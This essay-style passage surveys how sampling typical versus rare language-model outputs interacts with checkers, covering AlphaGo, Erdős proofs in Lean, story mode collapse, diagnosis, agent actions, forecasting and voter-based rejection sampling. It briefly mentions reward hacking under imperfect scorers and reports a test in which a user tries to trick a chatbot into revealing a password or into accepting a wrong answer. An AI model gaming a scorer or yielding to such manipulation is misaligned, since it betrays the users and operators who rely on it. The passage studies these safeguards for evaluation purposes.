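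The estimate came from a policy network, a neural network that had learned to predict the moves of strong human players. A sample of 100 moves from that network would have had about a 1% chance of containing move 37 at all, so a vote would practically never have returned it. AlphaGo used the network only to decide where to look first. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the search in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. The program tries out many thousands of continuations from the current position, and each time it begins with the move a that has the highest value of

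Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of continuations so far, n(a) is how many of them began with a, and c is a constant. Q(a) is the average result of those that began with a, estimated using a second network and fast simulated games, and it starts at zero for an untried move. The right-hand term is larger for typical moves at first but shrinks as the program keeps trying them, so the choice depends increasingly on Q(a). At the end, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

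Suppose c is 5 and results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The usual move has a probability of 40% and an average result of 0.05, and the rare move has a probability of 0.01%. If we ignore all other moves, the search first tries the rare move after about 17,000 continuations. If the rare move's results then average 0.2, the search keeps trying it, and it becomes the most-tried move by about 34,000 continuations.

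A short search can still miss a good move that has a low prior probability. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move also had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of being played, by AlphaGo's estimate. AlphaGo apparently hadn't examined the move deeply enough, and lost the game.

Silver and colleagues also trained a version of the policy network further on games against itself. This version played better on its own, but the search worked better with the network trained only on human moves. They suggest this is because human moves cover a varied set of promising candidates, while training to win concentrates on a single best move. So a narrower distribution can improve the average sample and still make discovery harder.

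### Generating and checking

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied a similar division of labour to language models. It looks for a program that constructs a mathematical object, and it repeats four steps:

1. Take a few high-scoring programs from a store and put them in a prompt.
2. Have a language model write a new variant.
3. Run the variant and score the object it constructs.
4. Add the variant to the store if it ran properly, and discard it otherwise.

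The store is divided into "islands" that develop independently, so that one early success doesn't take over. From time to time the system wipes the worst half of the islands and restarts them with programs from the better half. FunSearch took roughly a million samples to find a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, where the largest set known before had 496. AlphaEvolve (2025) runs the same kind of loop with stronger models that can edit whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49.

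Most of the variants in such a loop are useless, but this matters little because the evaluator removes them easily. The score is also exact, since anyone can count the points and check that no three are in a line. The search can therefore optimize the score as strongly as possible without the reward hacking that occurs with imperfect scorers.

Most mathematical questions, though, ask for a proof, which has no score. AlphaProof Nexus, another DeepMind system, has its models write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. When Lean finds an error, the agent receives the error message and tries again. According to the Russian news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44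 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences. A simpler agent that only alternated between writing and checking also solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. Most of the success therefore seems to come from combining a capable model with a checker, while the full system's more elaborate search mainly saves money.

### What a vote would have returned

Announcements of this kind usually leave out how often the model failed. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, fixed the problems in advance and reported every failure. Bloom, who maintains the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 open conjectures he considered difficult and interesting. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

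Further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, brought the total to five. The last column shows what a plurality vote would have returned if every attempt without a valid proof counted as a vote for "no result".

| Problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | Disproof |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | Proof |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | Tie |
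| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | No result |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | No result |

More attempts probably wouldn't have helped the last two, because a vote discards a proof that appears in only a third of attempts, just as it discards the administrator's diagnosis.

A vote that ignored failed attempts would have kept all five results, but only because Lean identifies which attempts failed. Without Lean, a model that found no valid proof might submit a flawed one, and the vote would then be between the one good proof and several bad ones.

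Voting only on whether a conjecture is true or false wouldn't have helped either, because a majority for "false" isn't a disproof. Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra showed that it can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's result on problem 74 also contradicted what Erdős and his two co-authors had suspected. In such cases, a model trained on the literature might also favour the accepted view, although nobody has tested this.

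#### New to mathematics, but typical of the model

The result on problem 74 complicates the claim that typicality filters out new ideas. No mathematician had found it, but Astra found it in all six attempts, so a new idea can be typical of a model's output. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that the attempts used three distinct arguments. AlphaGo's Move 37, by contrast, was improbable under a network that imitated people, and a separate search process found it. Rarity depends on the model, so an answer that one model finds only by luck can be the most common answer from a better model.

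Solving the harder problems still takes luck, and may not happen at all. Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, and none succeeded. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. Many of the solutions came from more than 700 manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI published on 6 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 372 problems were solved out of about 4,000 that OpenAI tried. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, so we can't tell how often a vote would have discarded a correct proof.

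In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had developed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that an MIT researcher successfully ran the proof's Lean code on his own computer. Two independent groups then declared "full confidence" in the 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, but the claim still faces further scrutiny.

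#### What the checker leaves open

Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solved problems came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). This is what one would expect if the Lean checker works.

However, Lean checks only the formal statement. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the real problem and judge whether the result matters. For example, AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine statements, but by Adamczewski and Bloom's count these cover seven problems, of which only four are unambiguously solved. Lean also does not check whether a proof is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature.

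Formal proof can also be very laborious. An OpenAI model's written disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, while Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the later Lean version at 1.2 million lines. A model may therefore have a correct new idea and still fail the formal check.

### The same story many times over

Stories have no correct answer to check against, and current models already repeat themselves often when writing them. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using five prompts no more specific than "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. About half featured a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's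 Secret". They used small models to save money, but observed the same habits in larger models from the same families.

A reader who asks for one story won't notice the sameness, because it appears only across many users' stories. A story can be good and still add nothing to the variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

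The words don't come from ordinary fiction. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. OLMo's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could also check the stories used in its alignment training. Fewer than 4% overall contained any of the 11 words, though the share rose from 3.0% in the examples for imitation to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Alignment training therefore seems to have greatly amplified a small minority of its examples, but these figures don't show why it amplified those in particular.

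#### Why people's preferences reward the familiar

One proposed cause is typicality bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who rate model outputs prefer familiar text even when it is no better. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the evidence, annotators tended to favour responses to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the responses were matched for correctness.

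Training can greatly magnify a small bias of this kind. Suppose people reward a response y according to its true quality u(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, α × log p(y), where p is the raw model's distribution. Training for the highest reward, with a KL penalty of strength β for leaving the raw model, produces a distribution proportional to

p(y) × exp((u(y) + α log p(y))/β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

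With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent on p is 6. If two equally good stories start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, they end at 92% and 8%. More or cleaner ratings wouldn't prevent this, because the reward model would be learning a preference people really have.

Preference ratings can't be the whole explanation for the drop in surprise. In the two model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini studied, almost all of the drop came during the first stage of alignment training, when the models imitate example answers and preference ratings aren't yet used.

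Narrowing is not inevitable, because developers can apparently train a model for variety, given enough examples of how varied its outputs should be. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent responses to the same prompt agree, and compared this with the rate among people. Before extra training, three of four small models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as respondents in large opinion surveys did. After training on enough survey answers, all four were close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and training moved those models towards the human rate too.

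#### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The most typical response to a request for one joke is the model's stock joke, but the most typical list of five includes other jokes, because a list of five identical jokes would be very unusual. In their creative-writing tests, this method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

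Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested the idea on names, with 44,782 stories from 20 models. Their system has the model write a story with blanks for the names, asks it for several sets of names with probabilities, and weights each set by

stated probability × exp(−λ × s)

where s measures how often those names have already appeared in that model's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The chance that two characters picked at random share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. That is like going from about 14 equally common names to 250. The method needs a memory of earlier stories, because a single request can't reveal that the model has already used Elara a thousand times.

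Simply banning the overused names worked much less well. The models began overusing other names, and the share of generated names found among real people fell by more than half.

### What selection narrows further

The output distribution already contains these habits before anyone picks a typical output. Lighthouses appear about 550 times as often in the generated stories as in the contemporary novels. But about half of the generated stories still have no lighthouse, and selecting typical outputs removes those stories.

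Suppose training leads a model to set 51% of its stories in lighthouses and no more than 10% in any other place. If a system drew 64 stories and picked the most common setting, it would pick a lighthouse more than 99.9% of the time. Nobody chooses stories this way, but picking the story most similar to the others also favours lighthouses because they are the most common setting, and it would make them practically universal among the selected stories.

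Language models can produce many more unusual outputs than a few samples show. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and 16.8% of those from the Ministral family began "in twilight's hush". Yet each model also produced roughly 10,000 to 20,000 distinct rhyming pairs. The most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31 to 50% of all uses, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems. The models can therefore rhyme in thousands of ways that they rarely use, and a rule that favours typical poems would make those rhymes even rarer.

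#### Do model judges prefer predictable writing?

Systems that choose among stories or essays more often use another model as a judge. If judges gave higher scores to predictable text, best-of-N would narrow the output even without an explicit typicality penalty. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work in which model judges scored predictable text higher than human raters did, and a study in which a model judge favored the usual AI style over less predictable human stories.

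They ran their own experiment to test whether training creates this preference for predictable text. They showed judges from each stage of training 200 pairs of stories by the other model family and measured how much the judges' choices depended on predictability, with length held constant. When judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point. The data can't rule out a rise of 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

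This is reassuring about the effect of training, but it doesn't show that judges are neutral, since the untrained OLMo-2 judge already slightly favoured predictable stories. The models in both families are also small, with 7 billion parameters, and there were only ten writing prompts.

When asked which story was more creative, no trained judge could reliably distinguish a story from the same words in random order, and one preferred the scrambled version 87% of the time. Best-of-N with that judge and that question would favour gibberish. Asking which story was better instead avoided the problem.

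### Most unusual outputs are worse

Defenders of typical output can rightly reply that a random output from the tail is usually a failure. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite research in which raising the temperature did little to make stories more novel but made them noticeably less coherent. Their own attempt to compare predictable and unpredictable stories of equal quality failed because the changes that made one family's stories less predictable also broke some of them. In the poems, such failures include "dimened", the malapropism "unrelentless" and "unwavsystem", apparently a corruption of "unwav'ring", all words that only one model family used.

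But the poor average quality of rare outputs doesn't justify discarding all of them when someone can recognise the good ones. FunSearch worked even though its average output was far worse. The reply does show that rarity is no sign of quality, so simply preferring rare outputs to typical ones would collect a lot of corrupted words.

#### Scoring novelty and quality together

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) ran prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise" through six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then strengthened the weights that mattered for the creative prompts but not for the others. In a word-association test, the share of answers made up of each model's ten most frequent words fell from 25.5% to about 15%.

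In all, 720 people rated answers from the original and altered models without knowing which was which. In one task, the models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. Originality rose by 0.36 standard deviations on average and surprise by 0.43, but usefulness fell. One of the top-rated suggestions, hollowing out a book to make a marimba, scored well above average for originality and below average for usefulness. When the models invented game-show challenges, originality rose by 0.40 and overall creativity by 0.24.

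The alteration also lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, by an average of 3.13 percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues tried to leave unchanged any weights that mattered for the test questions, accuracy fell by another 0.71 points. They conclude that inventiveness and factual reasoning depend on many of the same weights, at least as their method identifies them, and suggest separating the generation of ideas from their selection.

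Changing the request seems to have fewer drawbacks than changing the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that verbalized sampling did not reduce factual accuracy or safety, and in the experiment on names, the share of real names stayed close to its original level.

The evidence on safety is much thinner than the evidence on accuracy. Schapiro and colleagues tested factual knowledge, not harmful requests, and varying characters' names poses little danger. But a method that reaches further into the tail could also bring out rare harmful responses sooner. Some of the sameness may be a by-product of safety training. Many of the stories in OLMo's later training data involve adult content or other people's characters, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid these by falling back on the most innocuous examples, such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

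## Which deployments favour typical output

Searching more of a model's less typical outputs finds more good answers and more harmful ones, so its value depends on how well a checker can tell them apart. The checker can be a test suite, a reward model, another language model or a person.

Suppose a system draws outputs until its checker accepts one. Each draw is correct and accepted with probability r, and wrong but accepted with probability f. A correct answer brings a gain G and a wrong one a loss L, while returning nothing brings neither. The correct share of accepted answers is r/(r + f), so the average value of an accepted answer is

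(rG − fL)/(r + f)

Ignoring compute, the search is therefore better than returning nothing only if L is less than r/f times G. Limiting the number of draws makes the search return nothing more often but doesn't change this condition.

With r = 0.02 and f = 0.001, about 95% of accepted answers are correct, and the search is worthwhile as long as the loss from a wrong answer is less than 20 times the gain from a correct one. With f = 0.02, only half are correct, and the loss has to be smaller than the gain. The model finds correct answers equally often in both cases, but the checker is worse in the second.

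Rarer answers need a stricter checker. If r drops to 0.0002, f has to drop to 0.00001 to keep the ratio at 20. To show with 95% confidence that f is that low, the checker has to process about 300,000 draws without a wrong acceptance, which is feasible for a test suite but hardly for a human reviewer.

Without a search, the model usually gives its typical answer rather than no answer. Let a be the typical answer's accuracy on the questions for which the search finds something. If a right answer is worth the same from either method, and so is a wrong answer, the search is better whenever r/(r + f) is greater than a. When a is 80%, the search with f = 0.001 is better than the typical answer, and the one with f = 0.02 is worse.

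Mistakes rarely do equal harm, though. Clearing out old logs for no reason wastes an hour, while a wrong command from the tail could wipe a database. Suppose the advice about logs fixes 60% of full disks and causes a loss of half of G when it fails. Its average value is (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5)G = 0.4G. The search with f = 0.001 has a higher average value only if the loss from a wrong acceptance is less than 11.6 times G, and the search with f = 0.02 only if that loss is less than a fifth of G.

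Before choosing a method, a deployer needs to know how often the typical answer is right, whether any checker exists, and how much harm a mistake does compared with the benefit of a success. The deployer also needs to know whether someone can undo the action, because that often determines how large L is.

### Medical diagnosis

Typical diagnoses are right for most patients, because most patients have common diseases. But rare diseases, which each affect fewer than one person in 2,000, together affect over 300 million people, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. Those patients already wait an average of four to eight years for a diagnosis.

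*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) compared four models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and 28 cases of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Each model first named three possible diagnoses from the patient's history, then gave a final diagnosis after receiving examination and test results.

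| Model | Common disease: first choice | Common disease: final | Rare disease: first choice | Rare disease: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

For the rare disease, counting a model's second and third suggestions added only two or three correct cases out of 28. Giving the model the test results added between four and 12. With more information about the patient, the model more often gave the correct diagnosis first, which is better than having to find it among less likely answers.

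A preference for common diseases explains only part of the errors. Wang and colleagues identified 61 reasoning faults in the wrong final diagnoses of the rare disease. Nine involved choosing a common disease despite detecting signs of the rare one, while the largest group, 21, involved ignoring negative findings. The rare disease also affects several organs, so it might be harder to diagnose even if it were common. The experiment covered only two diseases, with one run per case, and used models that are now old.

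Common diseases can also look unusual. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation*, Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 25 such cases, sorted into four levels by how atypical they were. The correct diagnosis was among the model's first five suggestions in 67% of the least atypical cases, falling to 44%, 25% and 17% at the successive levels. The last two figures each represent one correct case, and GPT-4 is long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

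Voting has helped little with medical images. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, voting over ten samples per case raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 48.9% to 55.3% on 94 cases, but didn't significantly change that of Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5. Repeated errors may be the reason. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test on hand fractures, GPT-5 Pro was wrong in all five runs on 21.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 53.8%, so voting over those runs could not have recovered the correct answer in those cases.

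For some medical conditions, considering more of a model's suggestions wouldn't help either. *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting* counts a model as right if the correct syndrome is among its first 50 suggestions. Three open models still scored only about 1 to 2% on the rarer syndromes, compared with 13 to 16% on the more frequent ones.

#### When the usual answer is the harmful one

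A model that is unsure whether a patient is ill may tend to answer "healthy". *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a test that includes contradictory evidence, found that nearly all models recognised healthy cases much more reliably than diseased ones. A vote among a model's answers would strengthen this tendency. Choosing the typical answer would therefore be dangerous in a screening programme, where missing an illness does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up.

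*The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient with paranoid schizophrenia who writes that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do. For most people who write this, advice to call the police or go into hiding is sensible, so the model's typical answer treats the claim as true and may reinforce the patient's delusion. Both kinds of user send the same text, so the model has the same output distribution for both, and changing how answers are sampled cannot fix the problem. Even if the claim were known to be false, the right response could be to acknowledge the patient's fear, contradict him gently or change the subject, depending on the patient. The case shows why a developer who wants to serve unusual users needs more information about them, which stricter output filtering cannot replace.

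#### Tests as checkers

The rule about r and f also applies to medical tests, with patients in place of draws. Suppose 2% of patients with certain symptoms have a rare disease, and a blood test detects 90% of them but is also positive for 1% of the others. Then r is 0.018 and f is 0.0098. Starting treatment after one positive test is worthwhile only if treating a patient without the disease does less than 1.8 times as much harm as treating a patient with it does good. Requiring a second positive test, with the same accuracy and independent errors, raises that limit to 165 times. A model can therefore suggest rare diagnoses freely if doctors confirm them before acting, but not if it is a chatbot that tells patients what to take without that confirmation.

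### Actions that an agent proposes

An agent that maintains a server rarely needs an original idea, and its mistakes can be permanent. If losing the database is 1,000 times as bad as freeing some disk space is good, r/f has to exceed 1,000. With r = 0.02, the checker must wrongly accept fewer than one draw in 50,000.

Making the action reversible can be much easier than building such a checker. If the agent first copies the database to another machine, the only loss from a mistake is the time needed to restore the database. If that loss is about as large as the gain, even f = 0.02 is just good enough. The agent could then try the unusual diagnosis about the deleted file with little risk.

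When nobody can reverse an action, a sensible default is to vote on proposals before acting, as MAKER did in the million-step puzzle, and to ask a person if agreement is weak. Waiting for a reply does little harm if a disk won't fill up until tomorrow, but it does a lot of harm if an agent is halfway through moving a database and the service is down.

The timing of the vote matters as well. Suppose an agent takes a wrong turn early in 8% of runs, and from there picks a harmful action 95% of the time. Without voting, 7.6% of runs end in harm. A large vote on the later action alone raises this to 8%, because the harmful action wins every time the agent has taken the wrong turn. A vote at the earlier step would prevent nearly all wrong turns.

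Developers often don't know in advance which step is dangerous, and once a run has begun, they can't collect votes from the runs that might have happened instead. Voting on the whole plan before the first action avoids this, as long as the agent stops when it has to depart from the plan. Developers could also show the voters only the task and the server's current state, leaving out the agent's account of how it got there. This kept errors from spreading in the puzzle, where the current position contained everything needed for the next move, but a server's state doesn't show whether its owner approved a deletion.

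### Forecasts

Forecasting strongly favours typical output. Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, so a rare forecast that turns out to be right is of little use in advance. The usual method is to collect probabilities from several samples or models and take the median. If five forecasts are 62%, 65%, 66%, 70% and 1%, the median is 65%, but the 1% forecast lowers the average to 53%.

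People who combine forecasts often push the result closer to 0% or 100%, mainly because each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. Suppose three models start from even odds, and each gets a separate piece of evidence that raises its estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. The median is still 70%, because it doesn't combine the evidence behind the three estimates.

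If all three models relied on the same piece of evidence, 70% was already the right probability. A common adjustment raises the odds of the median to a power α, which would be 1 when the evidence is fully shared and 3 when it is entirely separate. Repeated samples from one model with the same prompt and sources share their evidence, so there is little reason to use a large α. There is more reason to use one when each model has searched for its own sources.

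Setting α too high or too low makes forecasts less accurate. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasting 93% when the evidence supports 70%, or the reverse, adds about 0.05 to the expected score. A deployer should therefore set α using past questions whose outcomes are known but too recent to be in the model's training data.

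A planner can use the median of a model's answers to estimate how likely a flood is. But a planner who wants to know what could go wrong, such as the unlikely ways a flood barrier could fail, needs the answers the model rarely gives.

### Procedures, proofs and ideas

Voting is best suited to exact procedures such as the million-step puzzle, while hard problems such as the Erdős conjectures call for many varied attempts and a checker. Difficult programs do too, but test suites are weaker checkers than Lean because a program can pass every test and still have a security hole.

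Idea generation hardly needs a checker if a person reads the results. Suppose the system shows every suggestion and one in 50 is good (r = 0.02, f = 0.98). Reading them all is worthwhile if the loss from a bad suggestion is less than 1/49 of the gain from a good one. That condition easily holds when a bad suggestion takes a few seconds to read and a good one saves a week of work.

| Use | Typical output | Available check | Suitable method |
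|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease with ordinary symptoms | Usually right | Tests and follow-up | Typical diagnosis |
| Rare disease or unusual symptoms | Often wrong | Tests and specialists | Several suggestions, then tests |
| Irreversible agent action | Usually safe on ordinary tasks | Seldom complete | Vote on proposals, or ask a person |
| Forecast | Hard to improve on in advance | None until the outcome | Median, adjusted using past questions |
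| Exact procedure | Nearly always right at each step | Rules for valid steps | Vote at every step |
| Hard proof or program | Often fails | Proof checker or test suite | Varied attempts, return one that passes |
| Idea generation | Familiar | The reader's judgement | Varied output |

### The same answer for everyone

The table treats each user separately, but the choice of method also affects how errors are spread among users. Suppose two systems are each wrong 10% of the time, and 1,000 administrators ask both the same question. If the first system's errors are random, about 100 administrators get a wrong answer. If the second serves one answer to everyone, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. Both systems average 100 wrong answers, but if the wrong answer breaks 1,000 servers on the same day, there may be nobody free to repair them.

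Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can do harm even without any such shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a more accurate ranking, which is identical for every buyer. Under two mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to buy the ranking, whatever the other does, yet the two firms hire worse people than if neither had bought it.

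For example, suppose two firms are each hiring from the same three candidates, only one of whom is good. A firm's own ranking puts her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. A shared ranking is better, putting her first 65% of the time, second 20% and third 15%. If both firms use the shared ranking, one hires the first person on the list and the other hires the second, so one of them hires the good candidate 85% of the time.

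If the firms rank separately, the first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm independently compares her with the one other remaining candidate and picks her 70% of the time. That adds 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, for a total of 88%. Each firm therefore has a 44% chance of getting her, compared with 42.5% when both buy the ranking. But if only one firm went back to its own ranking, its chance would fall to 42.25%, so neither does.

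Later work finds less cause for concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job however the firms rank them. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when every decision depends on a single ranking.

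They take the loss of information more seriously. Separate algorithms can correct one another's mistakes, and a single one tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates over those it has little information about. Combining many different algorithms into one ensemble could work at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt whether such an ensemble is practical to build.

The point about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to advice, because one patient getting a correct diagnosis doesn't stop another from getting one. Shared errors can therefore increase the number of people who never get a correct diagnosis. If two systems are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, only 4% of patients get a wrong diagnosis from both. If the systems always give the same answer, 20% do, and a second opinion doesn't help. Real systems lie in between, since models from different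 companies share many of their errors.

### Varied outputs, strict checks

A deployer can let a model generate varied outputs and use voting only to decide whether each one is acceptable, as Watts and Sokol do in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. The model writes a response, n copies of a checking model each approve or reject it, and the system returns it if at least k approve. Otherwise the model writes a new response and the checkers vote again.

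A rare correct answer can therefore still be chosen if the checkers recognise it as correct. In the server example, the checkers would judge the diagnosis on its own, and all of them might vote for it. But if most of them also treat clearing the logs as the fix for a full disk, they will reject the diagnosis, and the bias towards the usual answer will come from the checkers instead of the generator.

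If a checker approves a response with probability a, the chance that at least k of n independent checkers do so is

p(a) = Σ C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Let b be the share of responses that are bad, and p_g and p_b the chances that a good and a bad response get through. Then r = (1 − b) × p_g and f = b × p_b, and the failure rate among returned responses is f/(r + f). If one check costs c times as much as writing a response, each returned response costs

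(1 + nc)/(r + f)

times as much as a single unchecked one.

Watts and Sokol tested this on two prompts. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem whose answer is 7, and a scripted user then insisted that the answer was 5. In the second, a customer tried to trick a GPT-3.5 chatbot into revealing a password. Six checkers judged each response, and each test continued until the system had accepted 1,000 responses.

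| Test | Failures without checks | Failures with checks | Correct per wrong accepted response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 62% | 15.6% | 5.4 | 6.6 times |
| Password | 22% | 3.2% | 30 | about 11 times, by the formula |

The fourth column is an estimate of r/f. The algebra system with checks would be better than giving no answer as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than 5.4 times the benefit of a correct one. Without checks, the limit was about 0.6 times.

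The paper states that a response needed four approvals, but its main predictions of 15.5% and 2.2% fit the formula only if three were enough. The 22% comes from just 50 responses. In the longer test run, about 15% of the chatbot's responses were unsafe before checking, so the checks reduced failures nearly fivefold rather than sevenfold.

Watts and Sokol also estimate how the failure rate would fall if a deployer spent more. In their simpler estimate, which assumes that all bad responses are equally convincing, reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion costs 50 times as much as an unchecked response for the algebra problem and 41 times as much for the password. Their more careful estimate gives each sampled response its own approval rate, which raises the costs to 109 and 160 times. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate keeps falling exponentially as spending rises if the response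 that checkers approve most often is safe.

The one-in-a-trillion figures are extrapolated from 50 to 100 responses per prompt, and 1,000 trials couldn't confirm them. A single very convincing bad response is enough to make them wrong. If one response in 1,000 is harmful and checkers approve it as readily as a good one, then with 22% of responses bad overall, the failure rate can't fall below about 0.13%, however many checkers vote. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can rule out such a response among so many possible ones, and they advise anyone with high stakes to run their own tests first.

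An operator can easily save money by using cheaper models for the checkers than for the generator, and by collecting the checkers' votes one at a time and stopping once the remaining votes can't change the outcome.

### Sending disagreements to a person

Many systems could instead answer when their samples or models agree and pass the rest to a human reviewer. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, a review costs $10, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. If 30% of answers are wrong when the samples disagree and 3% are wrong when they agree, a review saves $24 on average in the first case, which is more than it costs, and $2.40 in the second, which is less.

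This depends on agreement between runs being a sign that the answer is correct, and in medicine it often isn't. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* tested models on heart traces and found that the most accurate model was the least consistent between runs, and the most consistent was the least accurate. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found that, under four of five prompts, GPT-4 was no more consistent on cases it diagnosed correctly than on those it got wrong.

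Different models can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested three models on classifying what had gone wrong in conversations between pupils and mathematics tutors. Whatever the true category, the models' most common error was to blame a gap in the pupil's understanding. In one case, part of the transcript was unclear and the human experts declined to give a diagnosis, but all three models gave the same one. A system that sent a teacher only the cases where the models disagreed would have left this one out.

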